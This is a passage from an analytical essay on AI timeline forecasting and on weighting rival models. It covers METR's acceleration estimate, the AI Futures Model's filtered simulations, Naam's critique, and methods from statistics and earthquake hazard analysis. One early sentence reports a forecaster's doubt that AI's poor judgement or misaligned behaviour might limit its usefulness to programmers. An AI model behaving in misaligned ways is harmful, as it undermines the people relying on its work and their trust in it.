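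The evidence for today's uplift was much less clear. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an uplift of 4, while a METR study had found one between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

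The doubling time depends even more heavily on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part of the uplift above 1 therefore doubled about every two months, or about every 3.5 months after the forecasters corrected for an AI model that was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo argued that employees' optimism wouldn't distort the trend much unless that optimism had been growing. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the later one is a geometric mean. The earlier figure is also so close to 1 that a small error matters. If the true value was 1.1, the seven months contained nearly five doublings instead of 3.6.

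Halstead raised a different doubt, that AI's poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might become the main limit on how useful it is to programmers. Uplift would then rise more slowly, even if AI's technical skills kept improving at the same rate.

### What the agreement between the methods is worth

The August forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

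| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo thought the agreement among the methods gave some reason for more confidence, and narrowed his forecast slightly. He had to do this by hand, because mixing three identical distributions produces the same distribution. Halstead, by contrast, thought his results from the model were too confident, so he lowered the chance of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

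Agreement among the three methods is strong evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. They use different data, and if Kokotajlo had badly misjudged what an Automated Coder requires on one scale, that method might have given a very different date. But all three use the same projections of compute and staff, the same equations for research feedback and the same estimate of today's uplift. Halstead noted that nobody had updated the projections since December. If the projections were wrong, all three dates would be wrong in the same direction.

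Suppose each method's date has a typical error of two years. The average of the three dates then has a typical error of about 1.2 years if the errors are independent, but about 1.9 years if they have a correlation of 0.8, which is hardly better than using one method.

The same person also chose the inputs to all three methods. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The AI Futures Project still thought its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they had tried not to look at the results. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's output before choosing his uplift parameters. Even without doing any arithmetic, a forecaster who already expects an Automated Coder in about two years may well choose an uplift, a time horizon and a revenue that current trends will reach by then.

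Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method. The group estimated that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method compares a published scenario with later events, so it is a better check than another extrapolation. But it assumes the rest of the scenario is right, and Kokotajlo had helped write the scenario.

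### METR's estimate and the 1.7-fold speed-up

Less than three months later, new evidence tested a part of the model that all three methods shared. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on AI performance, training compute and staffing. The team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

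From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is close to 2^0.8, or 1.74, which is what you get by attributing 80% of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale. METR's estimate of the overall pace varied with the choice of benchmarks and models, and the same calculation gives very different results across that range:

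| Analysis | Overall pace | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 1.31 |
| Main estimate | 2 | 1.74 |
| Highest | 2.9 | 2.34 |

For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, researchers need much more than a 1.7-fold uplift. If half of progress comes from growth in compute, which AI doesn't yet speed up, the other half has to go 2.4 times as fast. Researchers also need experiments, so their uplift must be more than 2.4-fold.

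The August model had made this very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Different weights could hardly have changed this, because the three methods differ in how far away they put the Automated Coder but start from the same estimate of today's uplift, and November was only three months away.

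In August, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's estimates. Most of this swing probably came from better information about the present, since the August figure had relied on surveys and private guesses. But outsiders can't fully check the new information, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

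### Keeping only the simulations that match

Lifland and colleagues kept the model's equations and parameter distributions, ran it as before and discarded the simulations that didn't match the new estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 of every 10,000 simulations reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. The dates in the simulations they kept became the filtered forecast.

The milestone in the November update is a later one than the Automated Coder. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The filtered model and several simple extrapolations now gave earlier dates:

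| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| The same, also filtered for a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 | later than February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| AI's effect on research per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
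| Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive before 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on the recent trend, and therefore on the figure for May. Suppose the part of the speed-up above 1 grows exponentially, as in the simple uplift model. If AI sped up progress 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, that part doubles every 3.3 months and the total speed-up reaches tenfold in November 2027. If the figure for May was 1.4 instead, that part doubles every 7.4 months and the total reaches tenfold in early 2029. Few people could say with confidence which figure for May is right.

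Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error in both its parameters and its equations, but they called the analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusion. In a typical simulation that passed the November filter, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which was better than in their simple extrapolation. If AI's taste really was that good, the model may only have needed a different parameter value. They also inferred that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently been adding more to the speed of research than earlier points. If the equations don't allow that effect to grow quickly enough, they have to change the equations.

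Filtering can find errors only in a model's parameters, because it keeps the equations fixed. It works well if at least some simulations represent what is really happening. If none do, some can still pass the filter because their unusual parameter values happen to imitate the missing cause. For example, if Anthropic sped up because it had more compute for experiments, a model that attributes the speed-up to AI's research taste will overestimate that taste and then predict further acceleration from it. The low survival rate was a warning that this might be happening, since a result with a probability below 4% can mean either that the parameters are unusual or that the equations are wrong.

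The inferred research taste can be tested separately. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. These results support the parameter explanation, at least for that kind of task.

### Causes and links that the filter took for granted

Several critics proposed explanations that the filter couldn't cover. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that compute for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings when the report came out, but grew less comfortable with that position as new evidence appeared.

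The blogger nostalgebraist suggested another cause in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then held steady. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak, so Anthropic's might also be a one-time result of large-scale training in reasoning. If so, the pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas in the filtered simulations it keeps rising. METR's account partly allows for this, because it gives other factors the larger role in late 2025 and applies the 80% only to the current acceleration. But the 80% is tentative, and the filter used the 1.7 derived from it without allowing for that uncertainty.

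Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, pointed out that, by OpenAI's own data, its researchers had increased their use of AI about tenfold since July and were changing about eight times as many lines of code. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If experiments limit progress, most of the extra code may be achieving little. Grendel1209 concluded that the data count against METR's estimate unless OpenAI's approach is very different from Anthropic's. This is reasonable but not decisive, because researchers could also be choosing better experiments.

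Even if AI did cause the whole speed-up, the speed-up doesn't show how quickly superhuman research would lead to superhuman ability at everything else. Tadepalli noted that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this link, for example because they expect AI companies to struggle to collect data outside AI research. Every simulation in the AI Futures Model includes the link, so filtering on the speed of AI research can't test it. METR's report therefore supports the 35% to 65% chance for AI that outperforms experts at everything much less than it supports the date for an AI researcher.

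Similarly, Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the report, found that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her post uses the same report as the November update, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft, so it is not an independent check on that update. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

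### Naam's comparison with tasks inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam objected to the forecasts on different grounds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks AI completes for their own staff. He used time horizons at the 80% success rate and estimated those of the newest models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

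| Estimate | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon extrapolated for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Horizon extrapolated for the best models of September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row uses an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributed the difference to the messiness of real work, since benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong.

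Errors in METR's measurements can explain only a small part of the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would reduce Naam's 33 to about 14. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

Ratios of time horizons can also exaggerate differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30 minutes. Both internal horizons fall in this range. If the companies' tasks are like METR's in this respect, a small improvement in AI could greatly lengthen those horizons, though the next tenfold increase, to several hours, would be much harder.

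The AI Futures Model can account for a constant gap by requiring a longer time horizon. If the gap is 33-fold, Kokotajlo's April requirement of one year, or 2,000 working hours on METR's scale, corresponds to about 60 hours of real work. Lifland's earlier requirement of 125 years, which already made some allowance for such a gap, corresponds to nearly four years. Reaching a horizon 33 times longer would take about 20 more months if horizons kept doubling every four months.

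Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. The evidence covers only four months at one company. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, no fixed adjustment to the requirement will be enough, because benchmark progress will keep getting further ahead of progress on real work.

Naam listed three objections from readers: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that some internal tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal when the time horizon is measured at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, however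 capable it is.

The objection about Anthropic matters most for the November update, which relies on METR's findings at the company. AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic while struggling with long tasks elsewhere. Grendel1209 doubted that the companies differed that much, given how close their best models are. Anthropic hasn't published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam called on it to do so.

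## What statistics and earthquake hazard analysis require of weights on models

Researchers in other fields have weighted rival models for decades. Statisticians have worked out how data should change the weights. Seismologists seldom have enough data to do this, so they ask experts to choose the weights and then argue about what the numbers mean. AI forecasters are closer to the seismologists' position, but statistical theory gives the conditions their weights would have to meet to count as probabilities.

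### Weights calculated from data

Bayesian model averaging is the standard statistical method for combining models. Each model starts with a prior weight, which is the probability the analyst gives it before seeing the data. The analyst multiplies this by the probability the model gave to the data that actually turned up, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new weight of model k = (prior weight of k × probability of the data under k) ÷ (sum of the same product over all models)

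Suppose models A and B each start with a weight of 50%. A gives a 60% chance that some AI will pass a particular test this year, and B gives 20%. If an AI passes, A's weight rises to 75%. If none does, it falls to 33%.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues complained in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999) that analysts typically select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident. Draper had already argued in a 1995 paper for treating a model's structure as one more unknown to average over. But in a comment published with the 1999 tutorial, he doubted that averaging always helps much. One of the tutorial's examples sorted patients with liver disease into risk groups. Of the patients whom model averaging placed in the high-risk group, 81% died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that pick a single model. Each figure had a standard error of five or six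 points, and Draper called the result "hardly a rousing victory". He expected the gain to be small when there are many observations for each variable. Timeline forecasters have few observations and many candidate models, so they have more to gain from averaging, but also less data for calculating the weights.

The weights can also depend on choices that barely affect a model's own estimates. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. An analyst without a strong opinion might start with a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, or equally well 100. The estimate hardly changes, but the wider curve spreads the model's probability over values that the data rule out, which cuts its weight about tenfold relative to the other model's. If the two models would have tied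 at 50%, the one with the wider curve ends up with 9% and the other with 91%. A forecaster who uses very wide ranges out of modesty could lose most of the weight to a rival who uses narrower ones.

### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is true. Yao and colleagues, following the statisticians José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, call a problem closed if the true model is on the analyst's list, even if nobody knows which one it is. They call it open if the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down. In an intermediate case, the analyst has a better model that is too unwieldy to use. Timeline forecasting is open in this sense, since no forecaster thinks that any published set of equations describes AI progress exactly.

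In an open problem, nearly all the weight can go to a false model. Suppose the data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The analyst doesn't know this and has eight candidate models, which are bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. All eight are wrong, and the closest is the one centred on 3. If the observations average 3.4, each one multiplies the odds of 3 over 4 by about 1.1 on average. After 50 observations, the model centred on 3 has more than 99% of the weight. The analyst would be nearly certain of a false model, and more data would increase that certainty.

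In stacking, the analyst instead leaves out one observation at a time, has each model predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. In the example, with plenty of data, this puts roughly 60% on the model centred on 3 and 40% on the one centred on 4. The combination predicts better than either model alone, though its curve is a little too wide.

However, the weights no longer mean the same thing. Yao and colleagues used stacking to predict which of 3,020 households in Bangladesh would switch away from wells contaminated with arsenic. A simple model received 9% of the weight even though it was a special case of the model with the most weight. The 9% measures how much the simple model adds to the combined prediction. It can't be the probability that the simple model is right and the other wrong, because the general model is right whenever its special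 case is. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) recommends stacking for the social sciences on the grounds that a basic aim of statistics is to predict well.

Yao and colleagues would ideally replace both methods with continuous model expansion, which means building a larger model that contains the separate ones as special cases. Here the analyst would let the centre of the curve be any number and estimate it from the data as 3.4. This is the statistical case for a nested family, such as the adjustable time-horizon curve in the AI Futures Model. But expansion adds only the possibilities the analyst thought of. If the data had come from a curve with two humps, moving the centre of a single bell curve would not have found that shape.

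Duplicate models also distort Bayesian averaging. After 15 observations in the example, the model centred on 3 has about 82% of the weight and the one centred on 4 has 18%. If the analyst lists the model centred on 4 five times, giving each copy the same prior weight as every other model, the five copies together have 53% without any new data. Stacking isn't affected, because a second copy adds nothing to the combined prediction. With Bayesian averaging, the analyst can avoid the problem by giving less prior weight to models that resemble one another.

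No set of weights can help if the truth combines the models in some way other than averaging. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) repeats this warning from the paper it discusses. Suppose one model attributes all AI progress to compute and puts a milestone ten years away, and another attributes it all to algorithms and puts the milestone fifteen years away. If both contribute at the rates the models assume, and their contributions add up, the milestone is six years away, but every mixture of the two models gives that date zero probability.

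Stacking also needs observed outcomes, and transformative AI has not arrived yet. Forecasters could stack their models on quantities they can observe each year, such as time horizons or revenue, but the model that best predicts next year's time horizon might poorly predict when AI can run a company. Yao and colleagues found their method unstable with very small samples. An approximation it relies on was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter, so METR's 11 data points would not be enough for a model with three parameters.

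### Semi-informative priors: weights that learn from failure

Evidence can change the weights in a timeline model even when there are no past successes to learn from. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and knew only how much effort researchers had put in and that AGI had not arrived. In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

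The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such problems. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). Applied to AGI, this gives a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected the result because the rule also implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. He replaced the 50% with an adjustable first-trial probability, 1/X. He also made it possible to adjust how quickly failures lower the estimate, through a number of imaginary earlier successes that he called virtual successes. With one virtual success,

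chance of success next year, after n failures = 1 / (X + n)

chance that the first n years all fail = (X − 1) / (X − 1 + n)

Davidson thought the first-trial probability was probably between 1/1000 and 1/100, based on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and on how rarely a technology transforms society. Each value gives a different update rule, and he handled the choice among them by weighting them. Suppose two rules start with weights of 50% each, one with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and the other with 1/1000. The chance of 60 straight failures is 99/159, or 62%, under the first rule and 999/1059, or 94%, under the second. Multiplying these chances by the starting weights and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives new weights of 40% and 60%.

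| Years without AGI | Weight on 1/100 | Weight on 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 40% | 60% |
| 300 | 24% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 85% |

The weights move slowly because 60 years of failure would not have been surprising under either rule. Davidson's weights for 2020 are 39% and 61%. Updating the weights lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. The evidence has more effect on rules that give success a higher chance. If the two rules are 1/10 and 1/100, the weight on 1/10 falls from 50% to 17%.

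Davidson also included the possibility that AGI is impossible, giving it a starting weight of 10% in his central estimate. Each year without AGI raises that weight. If it starts at 20% and the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300, it reaches 23% by 2020. If the alternative is 1/10, it reaches 67%, which he took as a reason to doubt such high first-trial probabilities. There is no comparable rule for changing the 10% that Cotra reserved for requirements above the evolution anchor.

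Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but he changed his mind after working through an example with a button. Under theory r, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. Under theory s, the button never makes one. Alex gives each theory a weight of 50% and keeps those weights fixed. Before every press, he calculates a 25% chance of a sound, so he puts the chance of three silent presses at 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will stay silent forever, and three silent presses can't be less likely than that. If he updates his weights instead, the weight on theory r falls to a third after one silent press and a fifth after two. The chance of three silent presses is then 56%, which is consistent with his belief.

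A forecaster who publishes new dates every few months without reconsidering the weights repeats Alex's mistake. Davidson adds that the starting weights should not reflect the failure to build AGI so far. Someone who gives an optimistic rule a low starting weight because AGI hasn't arrived, and then updates on the same fact, counts that fact twice.

These weights are updated only on whether AGI exists, so until it does, they can only move towards the more sceptical rules. An AI that did most of a programmer's job would not change them. Davidson left such evidence out deliberately, because he wanted a starting point that readers could adjust. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 8%, with low and high estimates of 1% and 18%. He wrote that he had set the starting weights behind these estimates "using intuition". If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%.

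### Judgement weights over whole models

In January 2023 Epoch AI published a review of AI timelines that combined Davidson's model with four others, including Cotra's. Eight Epoch staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | What it extrapolates | Average weight | Range | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
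| Biological anchors | Affordable training compute | 50% | 14% to 83% | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | Years, effort and compute without success | 28% | 8% to 50% | 11% |
| Phase transitions | Past shifts to much faster economic growth | 16% | 4% to 29% | 8% |
| Insights | The number of major discoveries | 3% | 0% to 15% | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a human brain | 3% | 0% to 7% | 25% |

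The average weights gave a median of 2089, but the date depends heavily on who sets the weights. The person who put 83% on biological anchors would get about a 41% chance by 2050 and a median before 2100, while the person who put 14% on them would get about 16% and a median after 2100. Epoch AI warned that the combined result was sensitive to the weights and even more so to the method of combining the models.

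The review used a weighted average for the models because they start from different assumptions, and the weights could represent how likely each set was. For forecasts by individuals and groups, it used the geometric mean of odds, on the grounds that those people had already taken everything into account. The distinction is sensible, but a weighted average also requires that no two models can be right together, and here some can. Companies might train transformative AI as Cotra described while neuroscientists also learn to simulate a brain. If the 47% and 25% in the table were the chances of success by 2050 through two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 60%, but a weighted average of the two must fall between 25% and 47%. The routes are not independent, and Epoch AI noted that building AI would reduce the incentive to simulate brains. Both could still succeed,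 however, and a weight can't represent that possibility.

Epoch AI said it might add important new models later, but gave no rule for changing the weights. This is understandable, since only some of the models make predictions that anyone could check within a few years. Cotra's model includes trends in spending and algorithms that can be compared with data. The phase-transition model depends on how often the whole economy has changed its way of growing, and a few more years of data provide almost no evidence about that.

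### How seismologists weight rival models

Engineers who design a dam or a nuclear plant need to know how strongly the ground might shake. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates the chance that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength within a given time. Results are often reported as the strength that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The calculation needs a model of where and how often earthquakes happen and a ground-motion model, which describes how shaking weakens with distance. Seismologists have several of each. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023) explain in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)* that data can't show which are right, because earthquake records often cover only a few centuries and a full test would take thousands of years of data.

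Since the 1980s, the standard way to handle this has been a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a choice between models or parameter values. Experts give each branch a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. Following one branch at every fork gives a complete model with its own estimate of the hazard. The mean hazard is the average of these estimates, each weighted by the product of the weights along its path. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, gives an example for two Italian cities with five models of earthquake rates and three of ground motion, which makes 15 complete models.

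The average makes sense as a probability only if the branches are mutually exclusive (no two can be right) and collectively exhaustive (one must be right). In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) questioned whether any real tree could satisfy both conditions.

Branches are easy to keep separate when they stand for different values of one parameter, but harder when they stand for different models. Zanetti and colleagues point out that two sets of equations can look different and still overlap, and then the same idea counts twice in the tree. Using a few very different models reduces the overlap but makes it more likely that the tree omits something, and adding more models has the opposite effect.

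The shape of the tree can limit double counting. If an analyst puts two similar models on sub-branches of the same branch, they share that branch's weight, and a third similar model added there takes weight only from those two. In a flat list with equal weights, it would take weight from every model. Cotra's three horizon anchors could share a branch for brain-sized networks, which would then fork by the length of the learning episodes. Her forecast would stay the same, but the tree would show that one idea has 65% of the weight.

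Zanetti and colleagues note that "exhaustive" can also be understood in two ways. A strong reading requires a branch for every possibility, which is feasible for a parameter with a known range, such as the size of an earthquake. For models, it is more realistic to require only the plausible ones that scientists have published. The weights then depend on the state of the literature. If every published model contains the same mistake, a tree can meet this requirement even though every branch contains that mistake.

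Instead of using several competing ground-motion models, seismologists sometimes take one core model, called a backbone, and scale its results up and down. Douglas used this approach for Europe in *Capturing geographically varying uncertainty*. The scaled versions, called branches, can't duplicate one another because each uses a different scale. But they all share the backbone's assumptions about how shaking spreads, just as changing the parameter in a nested family leaves the rest of the equation the same.

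### What a branch's weight means

Seismologists also disagree about how to interpret the weights. OpenQuake's *Logic trees*, part of the manual for a widely used hazard program, describes an intense debate that has gone on since 2005. Zanetti and colleagues find three meanings in the literature: the experts' confidence that a model is correct, that it is the best one available, or that it is the one to use.

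These meanings can lead to very different weights. If a seismologist is certain that every model on the tree is wrong in some detail, all the weights are zero under the first meaning. Under the third, they can still add up to one, because the analyst has to use some model and exactly one of them is the best choice. Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, defended treating weights as probabilities in this way. He argued that the objection that they break the rules of probability holds only for someone who believes the branches represent true models.

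This works, but it changes what the average means to an engineer. A model with a 40% chance of being the best available may have a smaller chance of giving a correct estimate, since even the best available model might be badly wrong. The same is true of timeline forecasts. Epoch AI asked whether each model was "essentially accurate", which is close to asking whether it is correct, but then rescaled the answers to add up to one, so someone who doubted all five models would have had no way to show it in the final weights.

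The mean hazard is also controversial. Some seismologists say the mean is the hazard, and the spread among the branches has no meaning as a probability. Others report the spread. Marzocchi and colleagues explain the disagreement with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, 54% of the tosses will be heads in the long run. But if the same boy tosses the same coin every time, and nobody knows which coin it is, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%.

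An earthquake site is like the single unknown coin because the same laws of physics apply every year. Marzocchi and colleagues therefore prefer to treat the branches as a sample of what informed experts might believe, and to report the whole distribution. They add that the weights should account for similarities between models.

For a bet on one toss, 54% is still the right probability, whichever procedure chose the coin. The first arrival of transformative AI is also a single event, so a forecaster who averages over models can defend the result as betting odds. But the spread matters to anyone who can wait and learn more. A few practice tosses would be very informative with Tim's and Tom's coins, but useless if every coin landed heads 54% of the time.

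Zanetti and colleagues describe a procedure that a US committee set out in 1997 for collecting the weights in earthquake hazard analysis. Proponents put forward their models, evaluators judge how credible each one is, and a separate team combines the judgements. A scientist can propose one model and evaluate the others. The evaluators have to agree only that the combined distribution represents them as a group, or represents the wider scientific community. They do not have to agree on a model, or even on a probability distribution.

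One drawback is what Zanetti and colleagues call the "no one's model" problem. When so many people contribute, it becomes unclear who is responsible for the result, and nobody may believe it. The 2090 forecast that came from putting superforecasters' trends into Cotra's spreadsheet had the same problem.

Data can still inform the weights where they exist. *Toward a ground motion logic tree* describes how a European project asked six experts to weight ground-motion models and separately tested how well the models predicted recorded shaking. The project used both sets of results to build its logic tree. Douglas proposed wide weights for places without local records and updated them where records were available.

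### Five tests for a parameter that stands for a rival view

These methods suggest five tests for a timeline model that represents a structural dispute with a parameter. The tests apply to switches and nested families as well as weights.

1. People who hold the rival view recognise the option as theirs.
2. The options behave differently.
3. The modeller states the premises that all the options share.
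4. The modeller shows the result of each option separately.
5. Evidence can move the weights.

The requirement that people recognise their own view comes from the separation of proponents and evaluators. A modeller who builds an option for opponents may leave out what matters most to those opponents. The simplest check is to put all the weight on the option and ask its supposed holders whether they would accept the resulting forecast, and for the right reasons. They don't have to accept the weight the modeller actually gives the option. Epoch AI's review largely met this requirement because it took each model from its author instead of writing a substitute. Some people will reject every option because they think nobody can forecast AI with equations. Another parameter can't fix that, so the modeller should say that the model leaves their view out.

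Duplicate models show why the options have to behave differently. Whether they do depends on the question as well as the models. Davidson's rules with first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 give an 8.9% and a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036, so the weights on them matter. With 1/1000 and 1/10,000, no choice of weights could raise the chance above 1.5%, though the choice would matter a great deal for a forecast covering several centuries. Concluding that two options are equivalent also requires changing the model's other inputs, because the options might match at the default settings and diverge elsewhere. They might also give the same date but different predictions of what will happen before it.

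Modellers have to state shared premises because an open problem has no complete list of models. Adding a "none of the above" branch helps less than it seems to, since someone still has to decide what that branch predicts. Davidson gives a good example of stating a shared premise. He states that all his rules treat AI research as a series of independent trials, and admits that this is unrealistic. He also tests versions in which researchers have to reach several goals, and argues that a different family of distributions would not have changed his results much. Readers can disagree with that argument, but they don't have to search the equations for his assumptions.

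If a modeller publishes results for each option, readers can replace the modeller's weights with their own. The earlier calculation for two Epoch AI staff members was possible only because the review included both the individual weights and the probabilities from each model. The median of 2089 alone would not have shown that one member's weights implied a date before 2100 and another's a date after it. Separate results also show whether the options lead to different answers, which an average conceals.

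Evidence can move the weights only if each option gives a probability to something people can observe fairly soon. Ideally, the modeller publishes these probabilities before the result is known, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a favourite model predicted what happened. Weights based on judgement can meet this requirement too. A forecaster could write that a doubling time below four months next year would raise the weight on the superexponential curve from 45% to 60%. That commits the forecaster to a claim about how much more likely such a doubling time is under that curve than under the others, and critics can dispute it.

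An option can also gain weight without having predicted well. Suppose two options start at 50% each, and an event occurs that had a 4% chance under the first and a 1% chance under the second. The first option's weight rises to 80%, although the event was very unlikely under both. A similar concern arose with the AI Futures Project's filtered simulations. A modeller who updates the weights should therefore report how probable the evidence was under the option that gained weight. If that probability is very low, the right model may not be among the options.
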